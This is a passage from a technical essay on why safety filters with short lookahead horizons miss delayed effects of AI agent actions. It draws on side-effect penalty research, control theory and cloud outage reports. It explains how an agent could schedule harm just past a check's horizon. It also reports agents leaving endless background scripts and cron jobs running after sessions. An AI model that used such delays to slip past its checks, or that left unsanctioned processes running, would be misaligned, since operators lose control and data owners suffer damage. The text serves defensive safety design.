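However, "quiet" only means that none of the moves on the programmer's list would change the score drastically. A terminal set comes with a proof of safety, but nobody has proved that a quiet position stays good. For example, a bishop with no escape squares may be lost even though no pawn attacks it yet, and a search limited to captures would stop there and count the bishop at full value. A program that combines quiescence search with a maximum depth can still make horizon errors.

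### How optimization makes the gap worse

An example shows why a planner is likely to choose plans with a large loss just past the horizon. A machine has a fault that will break it at step 11, causing damage of 100, unless someone repairs it. A full repair costs 5. A patch costs 1 and delays the breakdown to step 12.

| Plan | Cost within 10 steps | Cost within 11 steps | Cost within 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
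| Full repair | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Patch | 1 | 1 | 101 |

With a horizon of ten steps, the planner does nothing. With eleven, it chooses the patch, which is the most expensive plan overall. It chooses the repair only when the horizon reaches twelve. Extending the horizon from ten steps to eleven makes the outcome slightly worse because the horizon then includes the breakdown at step 11 but not the one at step 12.

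A planner that compares many plans will find such cases even if they are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate plans postpone a large loss past the horizon, and that they score slightly better within the horizon than all the others. A random choice would pick one of the ten 1% of the time, but an optimizer would pick one every time. Replanning at every step gives the planner another chance once the loss falls within the horizon, but this helps only if repair is still possible by then.

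### Errors add up along the plan

A much longer horizon is a remedy only if the model's predictions are accurate enough to support it. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the other steps, it has an 82% chance of getting ten steps in a row right (0.98<sup>10</sup>) and a 36% chance of getting fifty right. To get fifty steps right 90% of the time, it would need an accuracy of 99.8% per step, which is about a tenth of the original error rate.

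This limits which systems a long horizon can protect. With 98% accuracy per step, an engineer who wants the whole prediction to be right at least 80% of the time can look at most 11 steps ahead. By the condition above, that is enough only if every unavoidable failure shows up within 10 steps.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this trade-off for planners that estimate their model from data. Such a planner can use a smaller discount factor γ than the one that measures its success, γ<sub>eval</sub>. Its horizon is then roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With *n* observations of each action in each state, the planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most the sum of two terms, with probability at least 1 − δ:

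- *R*<sub>max</sub>(γ<sub>eval</sub> − γ) / ((1 − γ<sub>eval</sub>)(1 − γ))
- (2*R*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ)²) √(log(2|*S*||*A*||Π|/δ) / (2*n*))

*R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, and |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term accounts for the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and it disappears when γ equals γ<sub>eval</sub>. The second accounts for the loss from an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data and grows with the horizon, partly because a longer horizon enlarges Π, the set of policies that could be optimal for some version of the dynamics. At γ = 0, Π normally contains only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward. Near γ = 1, it contains a large share of all policies, which gives the planner more opportunities to fit noise in its data.

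Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. The factor γ<sub>eval</sub> was 0.99, equivalent to a horizon of 100 steps. Even with 50 recorded runs of ten steps each, the best γ for planning averaged less than 0.65, a horizon of under three steps. The best horizon grew longer with more data. They found the same pattern in a tree-search program with an accurate simulator but too little computing time to explore every possibility. An intermediate search depth always worked best, and that depth increased as the program simulated more runs.

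These experiments measured average reward, so they don't show that short horizons are safe. With γ = 0.65, the first term alone allows a loss of 97 *R*<sub>max</sub>, and the most that any policy can earn is 100 *R*<sub>max</sub>. The actual losses were much smaller, probably because each action in these problems leads at random to one of five states, so its influence fades within a few steps. A follow-up paper, *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identifies properties of the rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. These random problems are very different from a system in which a cleanup job deletes eleven months of data overnight.

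The figures of 82% and 36% also assume that errors at different steps are independent, which is unrealistic. Suppose a model is always right in 90% of situations and has an accuracy of 80% per step in the remaining 10%. Its average accuracy is still 98%, but it gets fifty steps right about 90% of the time. In the situations it handles badly, it gets ten steps right only 11% of the time. An engineer who knows only the average accuracy can't distinguish this model from one whose errors are independent.

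Errors also affect the predictions that follow them. As Thomas and colleagues explain, the model takes its own wrong prediction as the next input, which may be unlike anything in its training data, so accuracy tends to get worse along the plan. This makes the steps after an error less than 98% reliable, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless prediction, because the first error already rules that out. A prediction with an error in it can still lead to the right conclusion about safety, for example if feedback brings the system back on course. But the optimizer is especially likely to select any plans that the model wrongly rates as efficient and safe, so the model may be less accurate on the chosen plan than on plans in general.

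### When no horizon is long enough

Even with a perfect model, no check of fixed length can detect every unavoidable failure if the delay before failure has no upper bound. Suppose a counter starts at some whole number and falls by one at each step, whatever anyone does, and the system fails when it reaches zero. A check of *H* steps accepts every state in which the counter is above *H*, although all of them lead to failure. But if the counter can never start above 1,000, a check of 1,000 steps detects every failure.

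Random delays can have the same effect. Suppose an agent deletes log files, and each day there is a 1% chance that an auditor asks for them. The request will almost certainly come eventually, but after 90 days there is still a 40% chance that it hasn't. A longer horizon reduces this probability, but never to zero.

Engineers can sometimes shorten the delay by treating an earlier event as the violation. In the retention example, the quarterly report fails almost 20 days after the session ends. If the constraint is that the table must always hold 90 days of rows, the violation occurs at 02:00, less than 11 hours after the session. But to write that constraint, someone has to know that the report needs those rows. Without it, a check would have to look 20 days ahead in this case, and perhaps a year ahead if the report were annual. And if the scheduler accepts any date, an agent can schedule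 a deletion for the day after the check's horizon, however long that is.

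## What a delayed effect is and where it sits in the state

A check can't detect an effect that starts after its horizon, because until then everything looks as if the agent had done nothing. Comparing an action with doing nothing gives a definition of a delayed effect and suggests what a check would have to look at to catch one early.

### A difference from doing nothing

Research on the side effects of reinforcement learning agents relies on the same comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) assumes that an agent can always choose a "noop", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Suppose the agent takes action *a* at time *t* and then does nothing. Let *s<sub>t+k</sub>* be the state *k* steps after *t*, and let *s′<sub>t+k</sub>* be the state at the same time if the agent had also done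 nothing at *t*. Let φ be a feature of the state, such as the rows in a table. The action has an effect on φ if φ(*s<sub>t+k</sub>*) and φ(*s′<sub>t+k</sub>*) differ for some *k*. The smallest such *k* is the lag *d*. If *d* is greater than 1, the effect is delayed, and it is pending until the lag has passed.

One action can have several lags. In the retention example, the number in the settings changes immediately, the rows differ after 11 hours, and the quarterly report differs after almost 20 days.

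Chance events have to turn out the same way on both sides of the comparison. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If an agent breaks the vase when the person would not have, the agent has caused the damage. In a simulator, researchers can use the same random numbers for both runs. The paper leaves open how to do this outside a simulator.

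The choice of feature matters because almost every action changes something forever, even if it is only a line in a log file. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that many real environments are chaotic, so an agent may change the weather just by moving around. This usually doesn't matter, but it would if the change were a hurricane. Coarser features hide only some of these differences.

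Doing nothing can also be dangerous. As Lindner and colleagues note, a driving agent that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. If the disk in the retention example had been about to fill up, doing nothing could have stopped the database. The definition still works in such cases because it only separates what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway, and doesn't depend on which is better.

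### Inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues use the comparison to calculate a penalty that they subtract from the agent's reward. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase toward its end, where the vase will break. The agent receives a reward for taking the vase off the belt. If the researchers compare the current state with a world in which the agent never acted, an intact vase counts as a deviation because the vase breaks in that world. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back. They call this offsetting.

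The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current state only with what would have happened without the agent's latest action, so each action incurs a penalty once. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, with or without the action. When the vase later breaks, the baseline includes the breakage, because the vase would have broken whatever the agent did in the last step.

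An inaction rollout fills this gap. It is a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. Krakovna and colleagues run one rollout from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, then compare them at every later step. For each state *x* that someone might want to reach, they calculate a rollout value

RV<sub>*x*</sub> = (1 − γ)(*V*<sub>0</sub> + γ*V*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*V*<sub>2</sub> + …)

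where *V<sub>k</sub>* measures how reachable *x* is *k* steps into the rollout, and γ is a discount factor. Suppose *x* is a state with an intact vase, and *V<sub>k</sub>* is 1 as long as the agent could still rescue the vase and 0 once it has broken. If the agent has put the vase on the belt and it breaks two steps into the rollout, the value is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². In the baseline rollout the vase never breaks, so the value is 1. The difference is γ², or 0.98 if γ is 0.99. Comparing only the first states would have given zero.

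A loss that appears *k* steps into the rollout is weighted by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, so the discount factor again acts as a horizon. If each simulation step covers five seconds, the 11 hours between the changed setting and the cleanup job are 7,920 steps. At γ = 0.99, the loss of the rows would have about 3 × 10<sup>−35</sup> of its full weight. γ would have to be about 0.99991 for the loss to have half its full weight.

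Other rollouts end at a fixed time step. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. In one test, an off-switch ends the run unless the agent disables it within two time steps. If one of the other goals is to stay switched on, disabling the switch immediately incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waits one step can still disable it in the next. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the paper's γ of 0.996. The version without rollouts failed this test. The paper's planning agents simulate doing nothing until time step 9 and compare the outcomes there. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a comparison at a single later time misses every effect that occurs after it.

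*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline action but adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation to guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This adjustment presumably depends on finding out about bad outcomes, so a 20-day delay in learning of one would delay the correction by 20 days as well.

Rollouts can also discourage repairs. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Similarly, once an agent has cut the retention period to 30 days, the stepwise baseline already includes the deletion, so the agent gets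 no credit for changing the number back to 365. Turner and colleagues' penalty also counts improvements as changes, so the agent could even be penalized again for changing it back. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline that starts at the beginning of the task, but that makes offsetting possible again, and Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

The door example also shows that a rollout can be too pessimistic about an agent in the middle of a task, because it assumes that nobody will close the door. The assumption that the agent does nothing more is correct for its last action before its session ends.

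### Inputs still in transit

Control engineers deal with a simpler kind of lag. A car's communication system and brakes take time to respond to a controller's command. Suppose the delay is one second, and the car from the earlier example is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s. If a full-braking command is already on its way, the car will stop after 40 m. If the command on its way is to coast, the car will travel 20 m before any new command takes effect, leaving 30 m, which is too short to stop in. Position and speed are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine whether the car is safe.

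The remedy is to add to the state the inputs that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Yang and Ozay, 2020) does this for systems in which an input takes effect τ steps after the controller sends it. The enlarged state is (*x*, *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>τ</sub>), where *x* is the ordinary state and *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>τ</sub> is the queue of inputs. At each step, the first input in the queue takes effect, the others move up and the new one joins at the end. The enlarged system has no delay, so the usual theory of invariant sets applies to it.

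Liu and colleagues then work out which enlarged states are safe. Without disturbances, there are two conditions:

- While the inputs in the queue take effect, *x* satisfies the constraints at every step.
- When the queue has run out, *x* is in a control-invariant set of the same system without the delay.

With disturbances, both conditions need safety margins. The method requires an invariant set only for the original variables, which matters because the enlarged state can be very large. A car with two state variables, one input and a delay of ten steps already has twelve variables, far more than the usual limit of three or four. *Contouring Error Bounded Control for Biaxial Systems with Structural Flexibility* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for a machine with two axes and notes that the result still holds with input delay if the engineer uses the enlarged system for both the invariant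 set and the predictive controller.

Reinforcement learning has adopted the same construction. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to Bertsekas (1987) for delayed actions and to Altman and Nain (1992) for delayed observations. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) prove that without the queue, the process an agent sees is not Markov, meaning that the current state and action don't determine the probabilities of the next state. They also show that the queue multiplies the number of states by |*A*|<sup>*m*</sup>, where |*A*| is the number of possible actions and *m* is the delay in steps. With ten actions and a delay of six steps, there are a million times as many states.

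Derman and colleagues avoid storing all these combinations by using a model of the environment to predict the state that the queued actions will lead to, then choosing an action for that state. This worked better than the alternatives in 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps, but it depends on how predictable the environment is. In a small example from the paper, the environment switches between two states with probability *p* at each step, and the agent has to match its action to the state. With a delay of *m* steps, the best fixed rule gets a share (1 + (2*p* − 1)<sup>*m*</sup>)/2 of the maximum reward. If *p* is 1, the delay does not reduce the reward. If *p* is 0.9, the share is 90% with a delay of one step and about 55% with a delay of ten, which is barely better than guessing.

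When the delay varies, *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (2024) uses a second queue to record the delay of each action. Similarly, if a database deletes expired rows at some unspecified time, the state needs to include a range of possible times for each pending deletion.

### Why a check of the visible state gives the same verdict

For a software agent, the enlarged state is a pair (*x*, *q*). The visible state *x* is the part of the environment that the filter's constraints and terminal set refer to. The pending effects *q* are the changes to *x* that are already set to happen, each with the time or condition that will trigger it. In the retention example, *x* is the rows in the table, and the new setting belongs to *q* because it does not affect the rows until the cleanup job reads it.

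| Moment | Visible state *x* | Pending effects *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, before the agent acts | 365 days of rows | At 02:00, delete rows older than 365 days |
| Day 0, 15:20 | 365 days of rows | At 02:00, delete rows older than 30 days |
| Day 1, after 02:00 | 30 days of rows | On day 15, lose the backup; on day 20, the report fails |

Now suppose a filter checks only *x*, over *N* steps, and a proposed action *a* makes no difference to *x* until step *d*, whatever the agent does next. If *N* is less than *d*, the filter must treat *a* exactly like doing nothing:

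1. Take any plan that begins with doing nothing and passes the check. It leads through the visible states *x*<sub>0</sub>, …, *x<sub>N</sub>*.
2. Replace its first action with *a* and keep the rest. The visible states up to step *N* stay the same, because the first difference appears at step *d*.
3. The new plan therefore satisfies the same constraints and ends at the same point of the terminal set, so it passes too.
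4. The same replacement works in the other direction. If a plan that begins with *a* passes, so does the one that begins with doing nothing.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter lets *a* through unchanged whenever doing nothing is acceptable, unless a rule forbids *a* itself. A perfect model of the environment wouldn't change this. Neither would stricter constraints on *x*, because they would reject *a* only if they also rejected doing nothing.

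This holds even though the filter has a terminal set. The braking example needed only a one-second lookahead because distance and speed together determined what could happen next. The rows in a table don't determine what happens next, since the table can hold a year of data at 01:59 and only a month of data a minute later, although nobody has touched it. A set of visible states can't be invariant if something outside *x* can push the system out of it.

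### Restricting what may be pending

A short horizon can be enough if the terminal set also restricts *q*. Let the set contain every pair (*x*, *q*) for which *x* satisfies the constraints now and would still satisfy them after each pending effect, without intervention. Once the first pending effect has occurred, the remaining ones still meet this condition, so the system stays in the set. The set is therefore invariant without control, which an agent needs if it is about to stop. The filter can check whether the system is in the set immediately after the action, however long the lag is.

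In the retention example, the cleanup job presumably runs repeatedly, so the list of pending effects never becomes empty. But the filter doesn't have to simulate every run. Suppose the table must always hold the last 90 days of rows. If the retention period is at least 90 days, the job never deletes a row that this constraint protects, and new rows keep arriving. So if the constraint holds before one run, it holds after that run and every later one. The terminal set consists of all states in which the table holds the last 90 days of rows and the retention period is at least 90 days.

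With this set, a filter that looks one step ahead replaces the 30 days with 90, the closest permitted value. The job would delete 275 days of rows instead of 335, so if every day takes up the same space, the agent would still free about four fifths of the space it intended to. The data needed for the report on day 20 would still be there.

The filter has to represent both the 90-day requirement and the fact that the cleanup job will act on the setting. A stricter terminal set could forbid the agent from leaving anything pending, but it would also rule out harmless scheduled work.

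### Looking ahead by events

A planner can also reach a delayed effect in fewer steps by changing the unit in which it looks ahead. At five seconds a step, the cleanup is 7,920 steps after the agent's action, and the report's failure is 341,280 steps after it. Nothing happens in almost all of these steps. Programs that simulate factories or computer networks often skip such gaps. They keep a list of future events sorted by time, jump to the earliest one, calculate what it changes, add any new events it causes to the list, and then jump to the next event.

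The deletion is one event away by this count. The backup at 01:00 only reads the table, and new rows added during the evening don't change the old ones, so the next event that can affect the old rows is the cleanup job.

Fewer steps also leave fewer opportunities for error. At the 98% accuracy per step assumed earlier, a model has practically no chance of predicting all 7,920 five-second steps correctly. If it is equally accurate about events, it has a 98% chance of predicting the cleanup correctly. This comparison overstates the advantage of the event-based check, because predicting what a cleanup job will do is harder than predicting that nothing will happen in the next five seconds. It also assumes that the job is on the list.

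In a simulation, the list of pending events is complete because the program creates every event. In a car, the controller issues every command in transit and can keep a copy. Nobody has a comparable list for a company's databases. Some pending events are in a scheduler, where an agent could look them up. Others follow from a product's built-in behavior and are described only in its documentation. Some have no date because they wait for a condition, such as a disk reaching 80% of its capacity. Others depend on people, such as an analyst who exports the table by hand every January, and aren't recorded in any system.

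If the cleanup job is missing from the list, the equal-verdict argument applies again. The filter now checks the visible state and the recorded events, but if the deletion follows from neither, it can't distinguish acting from not acting. Looking 100 events ahead wouldn't change this, because the missing entry is the one that connects the setting to the rows.

### Delayed observation

A delayed effect is easy to confuse with delayed observation, in which the change has already happened but the agent learns of it late. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) presents a way to build shields for delayed observation. A shield is a program that replaces an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. The paper models the situation as a game in which the environment tries to reach an unsafe state and the agent tries to prevent this. It then computes all actions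 after which the agent can still avoid every unsafe state forever.

With a delay of up to δ steps, the shield has only an old state and the actions the agent has taken since. It computes every state the system could now be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. This amounts to deciding δ steps in advance. In the worst case, computation grows like |*S*|<sup>δ</sup>, where |*S*| is the number of states, although the method for computing the shield removes many hopeless states as it runs.

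The shields were tested in a driving simulator with half-second steps. A pedestrian could move 1 m per step, so with a three-step delay the pedestrian might be up to 3 m from where the car last detected them. The shields braked earlier as the delay grew, and the car never violated the safety specification. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

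For a controller that keeps running, the distinction between delayed actions and delayed observations hardly matters if the delay is constant. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) treats the two as equivalent, following a 2003 result by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht. In both cases, the controller has to choose an action for a state it can't yet see. But the difference is crucial for someone who wants to prevent damage. Until 02:00 on day 1, the deletion is a delayed effect, and restoring the setting prevents it. After that the rows are gone, and the 19 days and 7 hours until the report fails are a delay in observation.

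*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the same kind of shield, describes the controllability of a state as the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. By analogy, the longest tolerable delay for the changed setting is just under 11 hours if the rows must stay in the table, and a little over 14 days if restoring them from the backup is acceptable.

One event can involve both an out-of-date observation and a delayed effect. Suppose an agent deletes rows from a main database and then checks a copy that lags ten minutes behind. The copy still contains the rows, so the agent's observation is out of date. For people who use only the copy, the deletion is a delayed effect, and stopping the copying within ten minutes can still save the rows.

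### Irreversible effects and slow accumulation

Lag and irreversibility are separate properties. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase stands on an agent's shortest path and breaks as soon as the agent walks into it. The damage is irreversible but immediate, so a filter that looks one step ahead can prevent it if its constraints cover the vase. The change to the retention setting has a delayed effect and can be fully reversed for 11 hours.

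A vase dropped from a high-rise building, an example in the 2020 paper, is harder to classify. The vase breaks only when it reaches the ground, so the effect is delayed, but nobody can prevent it once the agent has let go. An email with confidential data may be similar if the sender can't recall it and the recipient won't read it until Monday. In these cases, a check between the action and its effect finds the problem too late to prevent the damage.

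Slow accumulation differs from a delayed effect because it begins immediately. Suppose an agent turns on detailed logging, which adds 2 GB a day to a disk with 60 GB free and will fill it in 30 days. A short check that tests only whether the disk is full will pass, just as it would if the agent had done nothing. But the free space starts to shrink on the first day, so a check that measures the rate can extrapolate to day 30. The untouched rows in the retention example show no such trend.

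The two can also combine. Suppose the same server has a job that deletes old backups whenever free space falls below 10 GB. The logs would reduce free space to that limit in 25 days, and the job would then delete the old backups in a single run. Someone could calculate the date from the growth of the logs, but would have to know about the job to predict the deletion.

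## Scheduled jobs, configuration changes and data consumers

Pending effects are changes that have been set in motion but need a trigger to occur. In software, the trigger is often a scheduled time, a program applying a changed setting, or a person or program reading changed data. The retention example has all three: the cleanup job starts at a set time and applies the new setting, and the quarterly report later reads the table.

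The trigger largely determines how long an effect can stay pending, who could discover it in that time and who could still cancel it.

### Scheduled and persistent jobs

A scheduled job starts at a time set in a scheduler, such as cron, the usual one on Linux servers. A persistent job, such as a script that checks a file every minute in an endless loop, is already running and continues until something stops it. The delay before a scheduled job's first run is known exactly, but either type of job may continue indefinitely.

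Both are easy to find with access to the machine. Cron can list its entries and the operating system can list running processes, so an agent could check both before its session ends. Anyone using the same account or an administrator account can usually remove the job too. But these lists rarely explain what a job is for, so an administrator who finds an unfamiliar script months later may leave it alone for fear of breaking something.

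Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe agents that created such jobs without any end. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents that ran around the clock on virtual machines. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, messaging, stored memory and a scheduler. In one case study, someone other than the agents' owner made four attempts to draw them into endless activity:

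1. The researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recently modified file, waited about three minutes at increasing intervals and stopped.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor that file, so that every check would change what Ash was monitoring. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. Both were endless loops.
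3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux treated its own earlier messages as coming from a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Flux also set up a cron job to check for new messages indefinitely.

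During the second attempt, the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash listed wasted resources, processes competing for the same files and difficulty stopping them later. It left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

The nine-day conversation used only about 7,000 tokens a day at most, but it had no end point. The researcher's requests had no end point either, so one could argue that the agents did as they were told. In the first attempt, though, Ash did the checking itself and could decide that it had waited long enough. A shell script can't stop itself this way unless someone writes a stopping rule into it. When the agent handed the work to a script, it lost its chance to notice that the work had become pointless.

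Shapira and colleagues designed these requests to provoke endless activity and did not try to estimate how often agents fail in this way. They also found that agents rarely used OpenClaw's scheduler to work on their own unless told to. Scheduled tasks frequently failed to run because of bugs. Such failures may limit the damage from an unwanted job, but they are dangerous if the job is supposed to undo something. If an agent loosens a security setting for an hour and the job that should tighten it again never runs, the setting stays loose.

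Stopping a job can fail too. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare coding agents with operating systems and test some of the differences on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When an agent runs a command in the background, it gets a task number that it can later use to stop the command. The experiments showed that this number identifies a wrapper program around the command rather than the command's own process, so the process can keep running after the agent has reported that it stopped. The experiments did not measure how often this happens.

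An agent's own list of background tasks is therefore poor evidence that nothing is still running. A filter that requires nothing to be running at the end of a session would have to query the operating system. It also couldn't assume that an agent without a scheduling feature has scheduled nothing. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code, OpenHands and AutoGPT have such a feature, while Codex CLI and Gemini CLI offer it only in part or not by default. But by default these agents act with the user's full authority, so any of them that can run shell commands could probably add a cron entry directly.

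Agents also leave things behind in ordinary server work. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent program and language model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a crashed machine, with three attempts per task. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked but only 38.9% of the checks on cleanup, and all 18 combinations left something behind.

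These percentages come from different sets of checks, so they don't mean that most successful repairs left cleanup unfinished. The agents also didn't see the grading criteria and may not always have known that cleanup was part of the task. Much of what they leave behind may be harmless, such as an incident record that is still open, but a forgotten process may keep changing the system.

A timer can also release work that someone has held back. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an example from 30 September 2026. A temporary restriction had paused operating system updates for a group of network gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Microsoft's cloud. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short period, and the restarting gateways all requested their configuration from the same service. An earlier change had made that service slower at handling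 each request, and the surge overwhelmed it. The disruption began at 20:30 UTC and ended at 02:15 the next day.

Someone who checked the restriction in advance could have looked up when it would expire. To predict the outage, they would also have needed to know how many updates were waiting and how much the other change had slowed the service. The expiry, the backlog and the slowdown each seem harmless on their own.

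A premature health check made the outage worse. The update process marked some gateways as healthy before they had recovered their configuration and routes, then restarted their backups, so for a while neither the gateway nor its backup could connect. The check at 15:20 in the retention example is premature in the same way.

### Configuration changes

A changed setting has no effect until a program reads it and acts on it. The program may do this within seconds, or it may not do so until a copy of the setting reaches its server, it restarts, or an unusual request requires the setting. In the last two cases, the delay may have no upper limit.

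After a configuration change, anyone who can open the settings can usually see the new value, and changing it back cancels the effect if no program has acted on the new value yet. It is harder to find out what the value affects, because this may be recorded only in the documentation or the program's code.

Restarts are a common trigger for delayed failures. Suppose an agent repairs a service by changing a setting in the running program, but doesn't save the change to the configuration file. The service works until the next restart, perhaps months later, when it goes back to the old setting. InfraBench tests for such problems by restarting the service or machine after the agent finishes. The agents it tested passed 80.9% of these durability checks.

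The restart brings the trigger forward, so the benchmark can detect the effect within minutes instead of months. This method works only if the tester knows the trigger and can set it off safely. In the retention example, the tester could run the cleanup job on a copy of the table, since running it on the real table would cause the loss that the test is meant to prevent.

#### Five minutes at Azure Front Door

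The following outages involved ordinary configuration changes of the kind that an AI agent with enough access could also make. Like the outage at Microsoft's gateways, they did not result from changes by AI agents.

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that directs web traffic through servers at more than 200 sites around the world. On 29 October 2025, a series of valid changes to customers' settings, processed by two different versions of Microsoft's software, produced configuration data that the servers couldn't handle properly. Microsoft's post-incident review, which appears in full in Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025), has the times:

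| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | The change produces the faulty configuration data |
| 15:36 | Servers in a pre-production stage apply the data and remain healthy |
| 15:39 | Most sites have the data, and the health signals are still good |
| 15:41 | The first servers crash and customers start to lose connections |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks all further configuration changes |
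| 15:45 | The crashes have reached sites worldwide |
| 15:48 | Microsoft's engineers begin to investigate |
| 17:40 | Microsoft starts to distribute a corrected configuration |
| 00:05 | Service is back to normal |

Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain why the health checks passed. A server loaded the new configuration, successfully handled traffic with it, and reported success. The crash came later, when a separate background step freed the memory that held old configurations and triggered a bug in how the program counted which pieces of memory were still in use.

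The protection system waited about a minute between stages, so each check had a lookahead horizon of about a minute. The crash took about five minutes to appear, and by then the data had reached most sites. More precise measurements of errors and response times wouldn't have helped, because the servers were working normally at 15:39. If the pre-production stage had lasted six minutes, its servers would have crashed before the data went further, but nobody knew beforehand that six minutes would be enough.

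The delay also corrupted the backup. Front Door keeps a "last known good" snapshot, a copy of the latest configuration that the servers have accepted without problems, to restore after a failure. Because the rollout seemed to have succeeded, the system added the faulty data to this snapshot before the crashes began. The engineers therefore couldn't just restore it. To keep the system stable, they also decided against using older snapshots and removed the faulty entries from the latest one by hand.

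In the retention example, the backup expires before anyone notices the loss. At Front Door, the system replaced the good copy before any problem appeared. A stored configuration helped in the gateway outage of September 2026 because the affected gateways were missing a configuration and their local copies were sound. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, they loaded those copies and reconnected.

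Microsoft has since changed Front Door's servers to finish all processing of a new configuration before reporting success. Tiwari and colleagues write that faulty data now shows up within 10 seconds at each stage. This brings the effect into the period that the check covers, as a longer horizon would, but without the extra wait. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the waits between them, which increased the time for a global rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes.

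#### Effects that wait for an unusual event

An outage of the same service three weeks earlier had a longer delay between the change and the failure. On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a different bug and produced other faulty data, which the protection system blocked. On 9 October, Microsoft's engineers removed the stuck data by hand in a way that bypassed the protection system. The faulty data spread to live sites, and some of their servers failed, mostly in Europe and Africa.

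The block had kept the data harmless for two days without removing it. No timer was running, and the data could have stayed there much longer if nobody had tried to clean it up. Someone who inspected the system on 8 October could have found the stuck data, but to foresee the outage they would have had to predict how their colleagues would deal with the data.

Google Cloud had an outage on 12 June 2025 after faulty code had sat unused for two weeks. Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a program called Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released the update region by region. Every region kept working because the new code would run only after someone entered a certain kind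 of policy, and nobody had yet.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields was added to the database that Service Control reads. Copies reached every region within seconds. The program crashed when its new code tried to use a missing value, and it crashed again after every restart.

Google's engineers began working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the new code everywhere, using a switch its developers had included. In one large region, full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database.

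The gradual release didn't expose the bug because the trigger didn't occur in any region during the release. Waiting longer between regions would have helped only if someone had entered a policy with blank fields in the meantime. A test with blank fields could have exposed the bug on 29 May, but a tester would have had to think of that case. When the delay has no upper limit, observing the running system for a fixed period can miss the failure, just as a fixed lookahead horizon can.

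These incidents were noticed within minutes because they cut off many customers. Companies publish reports mainly about failures that they noticed and that affected many people, so the reports provide little evidence of how long less visible damage goes undetected.

### Data consumers

A data consumer is a person or program that uses data from someone else. If an agent changes the data, the change doesn't affect a consumer until the consumer next reads the data. The delay was seconds at Google and is almost 20 days in the retention example. An analyst who looks at a table only when a customer complains may not read it for years.

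Effects on data consumers are the hardest to discover in advance because usually only the consumer has a record of who needs the data, if anyone does. A log of past reads can help if it goes back far enough. If the quarterly report runs every 91 days and last ran 71 days before the agent changed the retention setting, an agent that searched only the previous 30 days of logs would find no sign of it and might conclude that nobody uses the old rows.

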